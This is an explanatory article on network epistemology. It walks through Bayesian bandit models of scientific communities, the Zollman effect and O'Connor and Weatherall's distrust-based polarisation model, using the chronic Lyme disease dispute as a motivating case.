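# Network epistemology: modelling how agents who share evidence can end up polarised

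## Why people who share evidence can stay divided over a fact

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a community affects what its members believe. Researchers often build simple models, usually run on a computer, in which simulated people called "agents" carry out tests, report the results to their neighbours and revise their beliefs. Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, contrasts this approach with the more familiar psychological one, which looks for the causes of false belief inside individual minds. Researchers in the field have studied polarisation, in particular why a community can stay divided over a fact when its members share their evidence and all want to know the truth.

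### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) takes as its motivating case a dispute over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks pass to humans. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the mid-1970s, after hundreds of people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, fell ill with joint pain, exhaustion and brain fog. The entomologist Willy Burgdorfer later isolated the bacterium, and antibiotics greatly helped many of those infected. But Steere came to think that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all for symptoms they could not otherwise explain, and that some patients were taking harmful courses of antibiotics they did not need. His call for stricter diagnosis started a dispute known as the "Lyme Wars", and by the 1990s he was receiving death threats from Lyme patients.

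Thousands of patients, and the "Lyme-literate" physicians who treat them, believe that the Lyme bacterium can survive a short course of antibiotics and that much longer courses help people who remain ill. They call the condition chronic Lyme disease, and they cite experiments in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most physicians instead attribute the lingering symptoms to damage from the earlier infection, or to other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia. They cite randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics did no better than a placebo.

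O'Connor and Weatherall are puzzled by how much the two camps have in common. Both want patients to get well, see people with the disease, and read the same articles. Some physicians may be after money or influenced by industry, but O'Connor and Weatherall doubt that most are. Even so, each camp gives little weight to the other's findings. Establishment physicians regard the Lyme-literate ones as quacks, and the Lyme-literate ones think Steere and his collaborators produce biased science to benefit industry.

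The dispute over persistent symptoms after Lyme disease continues. According to the National Academies' *Research Funders Should Prioritize Finding Treatments to Ease Symptoms of Chronic Illnesses* (2025), 10% to 20% of patients have prolonged symptoms after standard treatment, nobody has validated a treatment for them, and the mechanism remains unknown. In *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms*, Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,371 relevant abstracts published between 2000 and 2024 and found that 39% leaned towards a post-infectious explanation, 37% leaned towards continuing infection and 24% were neutral. These shares are rough, since language models assigned the labels, and two human experts had agreed on only 91 of 150 abstracts in an earlier exercise. The split also varied by type of study, so the near-even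 totals do not show that the evidence is evenly balanced. Of the 20 abstracts from randomised trials that took a side, 17 leaned towards the post-infectious view, while animal and laboratory studies leaned heavily towards continuing infection. The trials are the more direct evidence on whether to prescribe months of antibiotics, and they favour the mainstream position.

In May 2026 the argument reached federal policy when HHS, the US health department, announced a partnership with the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), which endorses the chronic Lyme diagnosis, and said it would direct patients to the society's list of clinicians. *Methodological Quality Assessment with the AGREE II Scale* compares twelve European and American treatment guidelines, of which only those from ILADS suggested longer antibiotic treatment. Jeanne Marrazzo, who heads the Infectious Diseases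 Society of America (IDSA), welcomed the attention to Lyme but insisted on evidence-based treatment in Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science* (2026). In *The wrong cure*, a CIDRAP opinion piece, the physician Jake Scott says he thinks most patients who come to him with a chronic Lyme diagnosis do not have the disease. Campaigners, in turn, accused the IDSA and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of "a deliberate disinformation campaign" in a November 2026 press release, WebWire's *On the Front Lines of the Lyme Wars*.

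Distrust probably does not explain the whole disagreement, though. *Generalizability in two clinical trials of Lyme disease*, a 2006 paper, criticises the best-known negative trials but assumes for the sake of argument that they were sound. It objects that the participants, who had been ill for an average of 4.7 years and had already had more than three courses of treatment on average, were unlike the patients doctors see every day. A critic of this kind can believe every number in the trial reports and still not change their mind about treatment. Susnjak and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over another trial, in which patients' cognition had improved at week 12 but the gain had gone by week 24. Guideline writers tend to stress that such benefits fade, while sympathisers of chronic Lyme tend to stress that they appeared at all.

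That is a disagreement about what a result means, which O'Connor and Weatherall's model leaves out. Their agents agree on what a result would show if it were genuine, and differ only in how much they trust the person reporting it. So the Lyme case is better read as an illustration of the puzzle than as a test of their solution.

### Three meanings of "polarisation"

Zollman remarks that "polarization" is really the name for a large cluster of concepts. Three of them are easy to confuse.

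O'Connor and Weatherall use "polarisation" roughly as political commentators do. A community polarises when it divides into groups with opposed beliefs on a question and the division lasts. Suppose half the doctors in a country are nearly certain that long courses of antibiotics work, the other half are nearly certain that they do not, and no new study changes anyone's mind. These doctors are polarised even if their beliefs have not changed in years. This definition is the usual one in network epistemology, and the one that matters for Lyme disease.

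Many psychologists use "polarisation" to mean something else, also called "belief polarisation" or "attitude polarisation". Two people who disagree look at the same evidence, and each becomes more confident in their original view. This is a reaction to a piece of evidence rather than a state of a community. It can contribute to a lasting split, but later evidence may undo it. Several modellers have shown that people who update rationally can move apart on the same evidence if they hold different background beliefs.

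"Group polarisation", also a term from psychology, occurs when like-minded people talk among themselves and end up with a stronger opinion than any of them held at the start. It does not require disagreement, since an entire community could go through it and finish in perfect agreement.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A model of lasting disagreement must represent what an agent believes and how evidence changes it. Network epistemologists generally use probability theory for this. An agent's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent with a credence of .54 that a new treatment works better than the old one thinks there is a 54% chance that it does.

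Bayes' rule describes how to revise a credence on evidence that one takes as certain. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence that the claim is false. A credence of .8 corresponds to odds of .8/.2, or 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four, and the claim is that it is weighted. Heads has a probability of .75 if the claim is true and .5 if it is false, so each head multiplies the odds that the coin is weighted by 1.5. Each tail multiplies them by .25/.5, or .5. Someone who starts at even odds and sees one head moves to odds of 1.5, a credence of .6.

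Suppose Ann has a credence of .2 that the coin is weighted and Bob has a credence of .8, so their odds are .25 and 4. They watch forty flips together and see 30 heads and 10 tails. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5³⁰ × .5¹⁰, or about 187, which raises Ann's odds to about 47 and Bob's to about 749. Her credence is now about .98 and his is about .999, so the gap between them has shrunk from .6 to about .02.

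Bayes' rule on its own makes the Lyme dispute harder to understand. If people agree on how probable each result would be under each hypothesis, accept the same results as genuine and keep getting more of them, their credences should converge, unless someone started out completely certain. Ordinary conversation also tends to bring opinions together. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a 1950 study in which students in MIT housing tended to adopt their neighbours' opinions. A model of polarisation has to explain what prevents this convergence.

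### Choosing what to test, and whom to hear from

Ann and Bob see coin flips without having to act on their beliefs. A doctor, however, finds out whether a treatment works by giving it to patients, and will not usually do so while believing that something else is better. Economists and statisticians study this situation as a two-armed bandit problem, after the slang term "one-armed bandit" for a slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with two arms that pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by pulling the arms. In the version that philosophers of science mostly use, the agents all know that action A succeeds half the time, but they do not know that action B is better.

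What an agent learns depends on what they already believe. A doctor who thinks treatment B is probably worse than treatment A will keep using A, and will learn nothing about B from treating a hundred more patients with A. Early bad luck can make a good treatment look poor, and if everyone then drops it, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

Other people's results can correct the sceptical doctor's belief, provided the doctor sees them. In these models, a network is a set of agents with links between some or all of them, and linked agents see each other's results. In a complete network every agent is linked to every other, while in a cycle the agents form a ring and each shares results with two neighbours. O'Connor and Weatherall use only complete networks in their paper, so every agent receives every result. If the community still divides, the reason cannot be that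 the two sides saw different data.

### What earlier models of polarisation left out

Researchers had been modelling polarisation for two decades before O'Connor and Weatherall. In most of the earlier models, agents influence one another's opinions directly, for instance by averaging them, and listen more to those whose opinions resemble their own. Clusters of similar agents form and stop affecting each other, which produces lasting splits. But no opinion in these models is truer than any other, and agents never check their opinions against the world. That may be a fair picture of a dispute driven largely by religious or political values, and O'Connor and Weatherall give abortion as an example. The models are less useful for Lyme disease, where one of the answers is wrong and the mistake harms patients. Because they include no evidence, they cannot show whether a division would survive it.

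Before O'Connor and Weatherall's model, it was unclear whether a split could persist among agents who share the evidence itself. In 2006 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause added a true opinion to their model and let it attract some or all of the agents. They found that if the truth attracted every agent even slightly, all of them eventually reached it, so a split required some agents whom it did not attract at all. Erik Olsson's 2013 model comes closest to O'Connor and Weatherall's. His agents test a claim, update in a Bayesian way and adjust their trust in one another, and they can polarise. But they tell each other what they believe, not what they observed, so they cannot inspect one another's data.

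O'Connor and Weatherall approached this question with a framework from economics. In 1998 Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published "Learning from Neighbours", a model of agents who choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain payoffs and learn from their own results and those of the people they are linked to. Zollman brought the model into philosophy of science in 2007, treating the agents as scientists to study how a scientific community reaches consensus. His version represents an agent's beliefs about the question with a single number, the credence that B is better. O'Connor and Weatherall chose this version because it makes the distance between two agents' beliefs easy to measure. When they ran it unchanged, every simulated community ended in agreement, usually on the better action and sometimes on the worse one. They then made one change, having agents treat a colleague's results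 as less certain the further apart their credences are. Their paper, posted in 2017 and published in a journal the following year, reports that these communities often split permanently.

The agents in these simulations are honest, share the same goal, and do not favour evidence because it agrees with them. As Zollman points out, an experimenter cannot ask subjects to stop being influenced by confirmation bias, but a modeller can leave it out. If the agents still end up divided, then division does not require bad faith or wishful thinking, though both may well contribute to any actual dispute. O'Connor and Weatherall claim that discounting other people's results in this way is justifiable, though not that it is rational for an individual. They argue that scientists have to judge somehow whose work to rely on, and that a colleague who keeps reaching what looks like the wrong answer seems a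 poor choice.

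## Setting up the basic model: two actions, tests and shared results

O'Connor and Weatherall produced lasting splits by adding distrust to an older model, in which honest agents always end up agreeing. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) illustrates the older model with doctors choosing between two pills for morning sickness. Pill A, the standard treatment, works half the time. Pill B is new and in fact better, but the doctors know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A.

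### The procedure

A modeller decides which agents are linked and then runs these steps on a computer:

1. Give each agent a random credence that B is better than A, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Each agent takes the action they currently think better, n times, and counts the successes. An agent with a credence below .5 takes A, and anyone else takes B.
3. Each agent reports the results to their neighbours.
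4. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours' results.
5. Repeat from step 2 until everyone settles on one action.

Besides the network, the modeller sets three numbers. The table gives the ranges that O'Connor and Weatherall tried.

| Setting | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| K | Number of agents | 2 to 20 |
| n | Tests each agent runs per round | 1 to 100 |
| Success rate of B | Chance that a single use of B succeeds | .501 to .8 |

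If B's true success rate is .5 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is its advantage over A, the agents assume the only other possible rate is .5 − ε. For example, if B succeeds 60% of the time, the agents try to work out whether its rate is .6 or .4.

Results from A don't change any agent's beliefs about B, because a success with A is equally probable whether B is better or worse than A, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

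### One round, with numbers

Suppose B succeeds with probability .6 if it is better and .4 if it is worse. A success is then .6/.4, or 1.5, times as probable if B is better, so it multiplies an agent's odds by 1.5. A failure has a likelihood ratio of .4/.6 and divides the odds by 1.5. Successes and failures cancel one another, and only the difference between them matters:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

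For other success rates, (.5 + ε)/(.5 − ε) replaces 1.5. Weatherall (2025), in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, writes the same update with the binomial formula for the probability of k successes in n tests. That formula also includes the number of orders in which the successes could occur, but this number is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

A doctor with a credence of .6, or odds of 1.5, gives B to ten patients. If seven recover, successes outnumber failures by four, so the odds are multiplied by 1.5⁴ (about 5.1) and rise to about 7.6, a credence of about .88. If only three recover, the odds are divided by the same factor and fall to about .3, a credence of about .23. The doctor now thinks A is better and goes back to prescribing it. Unless a neighbour is still testing B, the doctor's credence will stay at about .23 for good.

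Such bad luck is fairly common. Even four successes in ten would lower this doctor's credence to .4. A treatment that works 60% of the time produces four or fewer successes in ten about 17% of the time, so a doctor working alone has about that chance of dropping the better treatment after a single round. With 100 patients a round, the chance is about 2%.

Neighbours' results add to the doctor's own. If the doctor sees three successes in ten and two neighbours each see seven in ten, the three batches together contain four more successes than failures, so the doctor's credence still rises to .88.

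The size of B's advantage affects how much agents can learn from each batch of tests. If B's rate were .501, seven successes in ten tests would raise a credence of .6 only to about .604, because that result is almost as probable at a rate of .499. A batch of ten would contain more failures than successes about 37% of the time. If B's rate were .8, the same seven successes would raise the credence above .99, and fewer than 1% of batches would contain more failures than successes.

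### How a simulation ends

A simulation can end with everyone using B. As long as somebody tests B, successes tend to outnumber failures, and the agents' credences rise towards 1. They never reach 1, so the modeller has to choose a stopping point. O'Connor and Weatherall stop when every credence is above .99. Zollman's 2007 paper on the model, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, uses a threshold of .9999.

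The other possible ending is a false consensus, in which every agent's credence is below .5. Everyone then uses A, so nobody produces data on B and the agents never correct their mistake. The agents need not be confident for this to happen, because nobody tries B whether everyone's credence is .49 or .01.

Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are .33, .49, .51 and .66. The two more optimistic researchers test it, and both get results that count slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of .4 if the new treatment is better and .6 if it is worse, so it multiplies everyone's odds by 2/3, and the two together multiply them by 4/9. The credences fall to about .18, .30, .32 and .46, and nobody tests the treatment again, even though it is the better one. The chance of two such misleading results was .4 × .4, or 16%. If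 the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, their credence would have fallen only to about .56, and they would have tested the treatment again.

Weatherall points out that lone agents with random starting credences fail more than half the time, because those who start below .5 never test B and those who start above .5 may be unlucky and give up. Communities of two or more usually reach the right answer under nearly all settings of the model. In a community of ten, the chance that everyone starts below .5 is about one in a thousand, and a single agent who tests B provides data for all their neighbours.

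### Why full sharing cannot polarise these agents

In Zollman's example, all four researchers multiplied their odds by the same factor. This happens in every round on a complete network, which is why the agents cannot polarise.

The argument is easiest to follow with the logarithm of the odds, or log odds, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Log odds are zero at a credence of .5, positive above it and negative below it. With B's rate at .6, Bayes' rule becomes:

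new log odds = old log odds + (successes − failures) × log 1.5

The successes and failures come from all the tests of B that the agent hears about in the round. On a complete network everyone hears about every test, so this last term is the same for everybody. All the agents' log odds move in the same direction by the same amount, so the distance between any two of them never changes.

Now suppose that the community stayed split, with some agents above .5 and others below it. Those above .5 would go on testing B, and everyone would go on receiving the results. Because B is better, successes would outnumber failures by an ever larger margin, and everyone's log odds would rise without limit. The sceptics would eventually cross .5 as well. The results stop coming only if every agent falls below .5, and then there is no split either. (As before, this assumes that nobody starts out completely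 certain.)

The agents' credences can still move apart for a while. Suppose two agents start with credences of .01 and .5. Once they have seen six more successes than failures, their credences are about .10 and .92. The gap has grown from .49 to .82, even though both agents now favour B more than they did and their log odds are as far apart as before. Once they have seen twenty more successes than failures, their credences are about .97 and above .999. An observer who saw only the early stage could mistake a difference in starting points for polarisation.

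The same argument puts an upper limit on the risk of false consensus. Since the agents' credences keep their order, the community stops testing B exactly when its most optimistic member does. If that agent starts with odds of 9 (a credence of .9), the accumulated results must favour the wrong answer by a factor of more than 9 before the agent stops. By a standard theorem about likelihood ratios, the chance that evidence ever favours a false hypothesis over the true one by a factor of R is at most 1/R. The risk of false consensus here is therefore at most 1/9. Averaging over random starting credences gives a limit of 1/(K − 1) for K agents on a complete network, which is 1/4 for five agents and 1/19 for twenty. The actual risk is close to the limit when each round brings weak evidence, and lower when the evidence is strong.

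This also shows that the modellers' stopping points are reasonable. Once every agent on a complete network has a credence above .99, the chance that later results will ever lead them all to return to A is at most about 1%. With Zollman's threshold of .9999, the chance is at most about one in ten thousand.

A lasting split therefore requires something that stops agents' beliefs from moving together. Agents might treat the same report differently, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where they use Jeffrey's rule to discount results from people they disagree with. They might interpret the same result differently because they disagree about how probable that result would be if B were better, as in part of the Lyme dispute. Or they might receive different results because some of them are not linked.

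### What Bala and Goyal proved

However, missing links are not enough on their own. In *Learning from Neighbors*, a working-paper version of their 1998 article, Bala and Goyal (1996) study a more general model with any finite number of actions and possible states of the world. They call a society connected if a chain of neighbours leads from every agent to every other. They prove that in a connected society, with probability 1, each agent's beliefs eventually settle and all agents expect the same payoff in the long run. It follows that if the actions have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one, as Bala and Goyal (1998) state in the abstract of *Learning from Neighbours*.

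The proof starts by supposing that Ann can see Bob's results and that Bob goes on using some action forever. Ann then sees an unlimited number of results from that action and learns its average payoff. She would not settle for an action with a lower payoff, so in the long run she does at least as well as Bob. Anyone who sees Ann's results does at least as well as she does, and so on along the chain. In a connected society a chain also leads back to Bob, so everyone does equally well in the long run.

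This theorem guarantees that the agents will agree, but not that they will agree on the best action. In a finite society there is always some chance that every agent begins with a long run of failures and abandons the better action. Bala and Goyal therefore studied infinite societies to find out when this risk disappears.

It does not always disappear, as Bala and Goyal's best-known example shows. Infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each sees the results of the agents on either side. Everyone also sees the results of the same five agents, called the "Royal Family". If B's success rate is .6, the example requires every starting credence to lie between .5 and about .69, so each agent begins by testing B once.

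Suppose all five royals fail, which has a probability of .4⁵, or about 1%. Every agent then sees at least five failures and at most three of the infinitely many successes along the line, from their own test and those of their two immediate neighbours. That leaves at least two more failures than successes, which divides everyone's odds by 2.25 or more. A credence below .69 means odds below 2.25, so every agent's credence falls below .5 and they switch to A.

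Without the royal family, the same society reaches the better action with probability 1. Bala and Goyal explain this using locally independent agents, their term for agents whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. An optimistic enough agent with a limited number of neighbours has at least a fixed chance, λ, of never seeing enough bad results to give up on the better action. For locally independent agents these chances are independent, so the probability that all N of them give up is at most (1 − λ)^N. With a λ of .2 and twenty such agents, this bound is about 1%, and with infinitely many it is zero. A single agent who keeps using the better action is enough, because the results then lead everyone else to switch through the chains of neighbours. A royal family removes this protection because everyone's neighbourhood then includes the same few people. Bala and Goyal show that the protection returns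 if, among other conditions, the society includes agents who start out arbitrarily close to certain of the truth.

Some experimental evidence supports the royal-family effect. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues had people make a guess from a private clue and then revise it after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Incorrect consensus was more likely to last in a royal-family network than in the other two networks they tried. The subjects shared guesses and had no further evidence to gather, so the experiment is better evidence about the danger of listening to the same few people than about Bala and Goyal's model.

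Lasting differences are possible when two actions are equally good. Bala and Goyal imagine two groups that start out preferring different actions. Both actions succeed at the same rate, but nobody knows either rate. Suppose that rate is .6 and the agents think it might instead be .4. Two groups of seven can then keep choosing different actions forever if everyone shares results within their own group and only one pair shares across groups. The agents in that pair see evidence for both actions, but more for their own group's. If everyone shares with everyone, a single action takes over with probability 1. The case has little bearing on Lyme disease, where one answer is worse for patients, though it may describe some differences in local medical custom.

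### What Zollman changed

The known action A was already in Bala and Goyal's first example, which pairs an action that succeeds half the time with one whose success rate is either above or below a half. Their agents each act once per period. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, Zollman added n, the number of tests per round. A round can then represent a study with n patients, and a modeller can compare communities that run large studies with communities that run small ones.

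Bala and Goyal's simulations are about farmers deciding whether to adopt a new crop. Zollman simulated small communities of scientists, for which the theorems about infinite societies are of little help. He ran 10,000 simulations for each network and counted how many ended in the right answer. His main finding about the shape of the network is that communities can do better when their members share fewer results.

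### What the simplifications leave out

Zollman thinks the model can harmlessly represent research as a search for payoffs, since a scientist who wants the truth and one who wants an effective treatment would behave identically in it. He is less comfortable with two other assumptions: that everybody knows how well A works, and that B has only a few possible success rates and everybody knows what they are.

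The first of these has some basis in scientific practice. Zollman cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that scientists should pursue the theory they expect to solve the most problems. A long-established research programme, unlike a new one, has a track record from which to judge this. But established treatments can also turn out to be worse than everyone thought, and the basic model does not allow for this. The agents also know in advance exactly how large the new treatment's advantage or disadvantage must be, whereas researchers have to estimate this from real trials.

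Weatherall describes a version that drops both assumptions. Each agent keeps two numbers for each action, a and b, which work as running counts of successes and failures. The agent estimates the success rate as a/(a + b) and adds new results to the counts. An agent with counts of 3 and 2 and an agent with counts of 60 and 40 both estimate a rate of .6. If each then sees three successes in ten tests, the first agent's estimate falls to .4 and the second's only to about .57. This version can therefore represent how much evidence lies behind an estimate. Weatherall reports that the two versions give broadly similar results, except that a consensus on A is no longer permanent. Agents who use A keep learning about it, and a run of failures can send them back to B.

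False consensus also depends heavily on the assumption that agents always choose the action that currently looks best. Bala and Goyal adopted it to keep the mathematics manageable, because agents who planned ahead would also have to consider what they could learn from each other's experiments. The assumption does reflect a real problem, which Zollman points out in his overview of the field. Whoever tries a doubtful option risks a worse result while the whole group benefits, so individuals may explore too little.

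Still, scientists do sometimes test ideas that most of their colleagues reject. Weatherall gives the example of stomach ulcers. Earlier work seemed to show that bacteria could not live in the gut, and other researchers thought a bacterial cause impossible, but in the mid-1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes ulcers. If the agents in the model occasionally take the action they think worse, whether by accident or as a policy, they always end up agreeing on the truth instead of a false consensus. Randomised trials have a similar effect because they assign treatments by chance, which produces data even on a treatment the investigators doubt. The permanent false consensus of the basic model is therefore best read as a warning about questions that people are unwilling to reopen.

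The agents' results are also unrealistically clean. The tests are independent, everyone counts successes in the same way, and nobody hides a failure. The number n sets the size of a study, but nothing sets its quality, so the model cannot represent a biased study of a thousand patients. These simplifications let a modeller show that a community may go wrong through bad luck alone. But the simulations cannot estimate how often real communities go wrong, because real errors often come from shared flaws in method, which larger samples do not remove.

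Bala and Goyal's agents ignore the information in their neighbours' choices. If a colleague suddenly stops prescribing B, they have probably seen bad results from someone else, and a perfectly rational observer would take that into account. This makes no difference on a complete network, where every agent has already seen all the results, but on sparser networks the agents miss some information they could have inferred.

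A single credence that B is better describes little of a scientist's views. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) instead give their agents two rival theories of combustion. Under the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should lose mass, while under the oxygen theory it takes something up and should gain mass. Each agent has expectations about what would happen under each theory and a separate degree of support for each theory as a whole.

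In one experiment the simulated world matched the oxygen theory. Eight agents could observe only how much gas a substance took up, and eight only the change in mass. The two theories started with the same prediction about gas. When the agents shared only what they expected under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. This does not contradict the log-odds argument, because Hallgren and colleagues' agents saw different parts of the world and shared beliefs rather than raw results. But scientists who work on different kinds of evidence, such as the animal researchers and trial investigators in the Lyme dispute, may resemble these agents more than they resemble doctors counting recoveries from the same two pills.

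## Choosing who shares with whom

Bala and Goyal's theorem guarantees that a connected community will eventually agree, but the pattern of links still affects how long this takes and how often the community agrees on the better action. Modellers usually compare a few standard shapes, including the complete network, the cycle, the wheel and the star. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to everybody else. In a star, every other agent is linked only to a central one.

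These shapes differ in density, the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents can form 45 links. A complete network has all 45, so its density is 1, while a cycle has ten, for a density of about 0.22. Agents report only their own results and don't pass on what they hear, so if an agent on the cycle tests B, only its two neighbours see the results.

### Zollman's 2007 experiment

Zollman ran the basic model on cycles, wheels and complete networks of three to ten agents. At every size, agents in the cycle reached the truth most often and those in the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. So a community can be more reliable when its members share fewer results, a finding now known as the Zollman effect.

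With ten agents, 1,000 tests each per round and a success rate of .501 for B, about 89% of simulations end with everyone using B on a complete network, where each agent hears from all nine colleagues. On a cycle, where each agent hears from only two, the figure is about 97%. The remaining simulations end in false consensus.

This problem is very hard for the agents because B is so slightly better than A that a batch of 1,000 tests contains more failures than successes about 46% of the time. The complete network's risk of false consensus here is also close to its upper limit of 1/(K − 1), which is 1/9, or about 11%, for ten agents.

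The complete network's advantage was that it needed far fewer rounds to reach the truth. It became faster as Zollman added agents, because each one contributed data to everybody, whereas cycles and wheels became slower as they grew.

Three shapes are a small sample, so he also simulated every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and sparser networks did better. The only other measure that improved the prediction was how often an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, with fewer such links leading to more success. How unevenly the links were distributed made no difference. In these small communities, the wheel did poorly because of its number of links, not the prominence of its central agent, which limits how far the lesson of Bala and Goyal's royal family applies.

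In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the network in two. The five fastest networks were complete or at most three links short. Sometimes a small gain in reliability required much more time.

Zollman does not think either speed or reliability should always come first. Waiting for a more reliable answer makes sense if a mistake would be serious and delay would do little harm. But in medicine, patients receive the worse treatment in the meantime. If the new treatment is the worse one, every community drops it in the end, so a sparse network delays the answer without making it more reliable.

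### Why bad luck does more damage when everyone hears about it

Zollman's four medical researchers all gave up on the better treatment after two bad results, but a sparser network would have prevented this. If the four are arranged in a cycle with the two optimists opposite each other, each optimist shares results with both sceptics but not with the other optimist. The two bad results still lower the sceptics' credences to .18 and .30. But each optimist has seen only one bad result, so their credences fall to .41 and .56, and the researcher at .56 tests the treatment again.

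A good result multiplies the odds by 1.5. If this researcher then sees three more good results than bad ones, the sceptic at .30 rises to .59 and starts testing the treatment too. One good result from that sceptic is then enough to get the other optimist testing again. Recovery isn't certain, since one more bad result at the start would have made the last tester give up, but the cycle gives the community a chance to recover that the complete network did not.

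Zollman found the same pattern when he compared the complete six-agent network with the most reliable six-agent network. After disappointing results from B, about four times as many agents switched actions on the complete network as on the other. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers in the next round. In both networks, only that agent was producing new data on B, so the difference came from how close the agent already was to giving up. On the complete network, everyone's earlier bad results had pulled that agent's credence towards .5.

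Sharing does harm in this model only because it can lead agents to stop collecting data. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who each gathered one piece of evidence per round, whatever they believed. When these agents interpreted the evidence correctly, those who shared it were more accurate than those who kept it to themselves, because sharing gave them more evidence without stopping anyone from collecting it.

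### Stubborn agents and transient diversity

In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which agents are unsure about both actions and keep running counts for each, as in the version Weatherall describes. The two actions had success rates of .5 and .499. Each count started at a random number between 0 and 4, so a single batch of 1,000 tests would far outweigh an agent's initial opinion. After 10,000 rounds, the cycle had again succeeded most often and the complete network least often.

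Zollman then made the agents more stubborn by allowing starting counts in the thousands, so a batch of 1,000 tests shifted their estimates much less.

In communities of seven, the cycle still did best when starting counts ranged up to 1,000. When they ranged up to about 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, and with still larger counts the complete network was clearly best. Stubborn agents do not abandon an action after one bad batch, so they have less need for a sparse network to protect them. But they need a lot of evidence to correct their initial mistakes, and a complete network supplies it faster.

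Stubborn agents on sparse networks did poorly partly because Zollman stopped the simulations after 10,000 rounds and counted any community that had not yet agreed as a failure. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, point out that all the networks reach the correct theory if the simulation runs long enough, so the disagreement in these communities was temporary.

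Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for them to test each option properly, and then ends. Either a sparse network or stubborn agents can provide it, but the two together make the disagreement last too long.

Philosophers of science had already asked how to keep some researchers working on unpopular theories. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens proposed that science does this through its rewards, because a scientist who backs an unlikely theory can gain a lot of credit if it turns out to be right. On this view, some scientists work on theories they believe are false. Zollman proposes limiting communication instead, which lets every scientist pursue the theory they think best.

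Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers for decades. Zollman suggests that the field might have done better if fewer people had read the study, or if more had been stubborn enough to doubt it.

The example fits transient diversity better than it fits the details of the model. Palmer's mistake came from using a stain that does not show the bacterium well, not from an unlucky sample, so a study ten times as large would have had the same flaw. Still, a researcher who had not heard of Palmer's result might have kept looking and tried a different stain.

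### How large the effect is

Zollman believed that the ordering of the cycle, wheel and complete network would stay the same whatever the settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by running the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. B's success rate varied from .501 to .7, the size of the community from 4 to 100, and the batch size over a wide range. The cycle had a noticeable advantage in only a small part of the range of settings tested.

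The table shows how quickly the advantage shrinks when each agent runs 1,000 tests a round.

| Agents | Success rate of B | Batches with more failures than successes | Cycle's advantage in reaching the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 10 | .51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 10 | .525 or more | 5% or less | none detected |
| 100 | .501 | 46% | about 0.9 points |

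When B is clearly better, misleading batches are rare and nearly every community succeeds, so a sparse network has few mistakes to prevent.

Rosenstock and colleagues also found that, with ten agents and B at .51, the cycle's advantage was greatest when agents ran few tests per round. Agents need about the same total number of results to settle on a belief, however the results are divided into rounds. But with smaller batches they reconsider more often, so they have more chances to give up on B during a short run of bad luck.

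In a community of 100, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the complete network's success to the amount of data a large community pools. A larger community is also likely to include a more optimistic member. With 100 agents, this alone limits the risk of false consensus to 1/99, or about 1%, close to the complete network's 0.88% in the simulations.

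They never saw the complete network beat the cycle in this model, so Zollman's ordering may hold everywhere, though by margins too small to detect. A difference that small would be a poor reason to make a community a hundred times slower.

### Whether it matters for hard problems

Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that sharing less is the best response, even where the effect is real. Sharing less helps when good data are scarce, which seems an odd time to advise researchers to withhold data. They suggest that communities could instead have members who keep investigating both options.

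A model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this suggestion. Its agents occasionally try the action that has done worse so far. The cycle does better than the complete network when agents explore rarely, and worse when they explore often. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and found that the gap between the networks shrank at both rates as the better action became easier to identify.

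Zollman now accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. People facing an easy problem will probably solve it on their own, so diversity adds little. He still thinks it helps with hard problems, and he cites similar results from other models and some laboratory experiments. He also acknowledges that preserving diversity delays consensus and that some ways of preserving it are especially likely to polarise a community.

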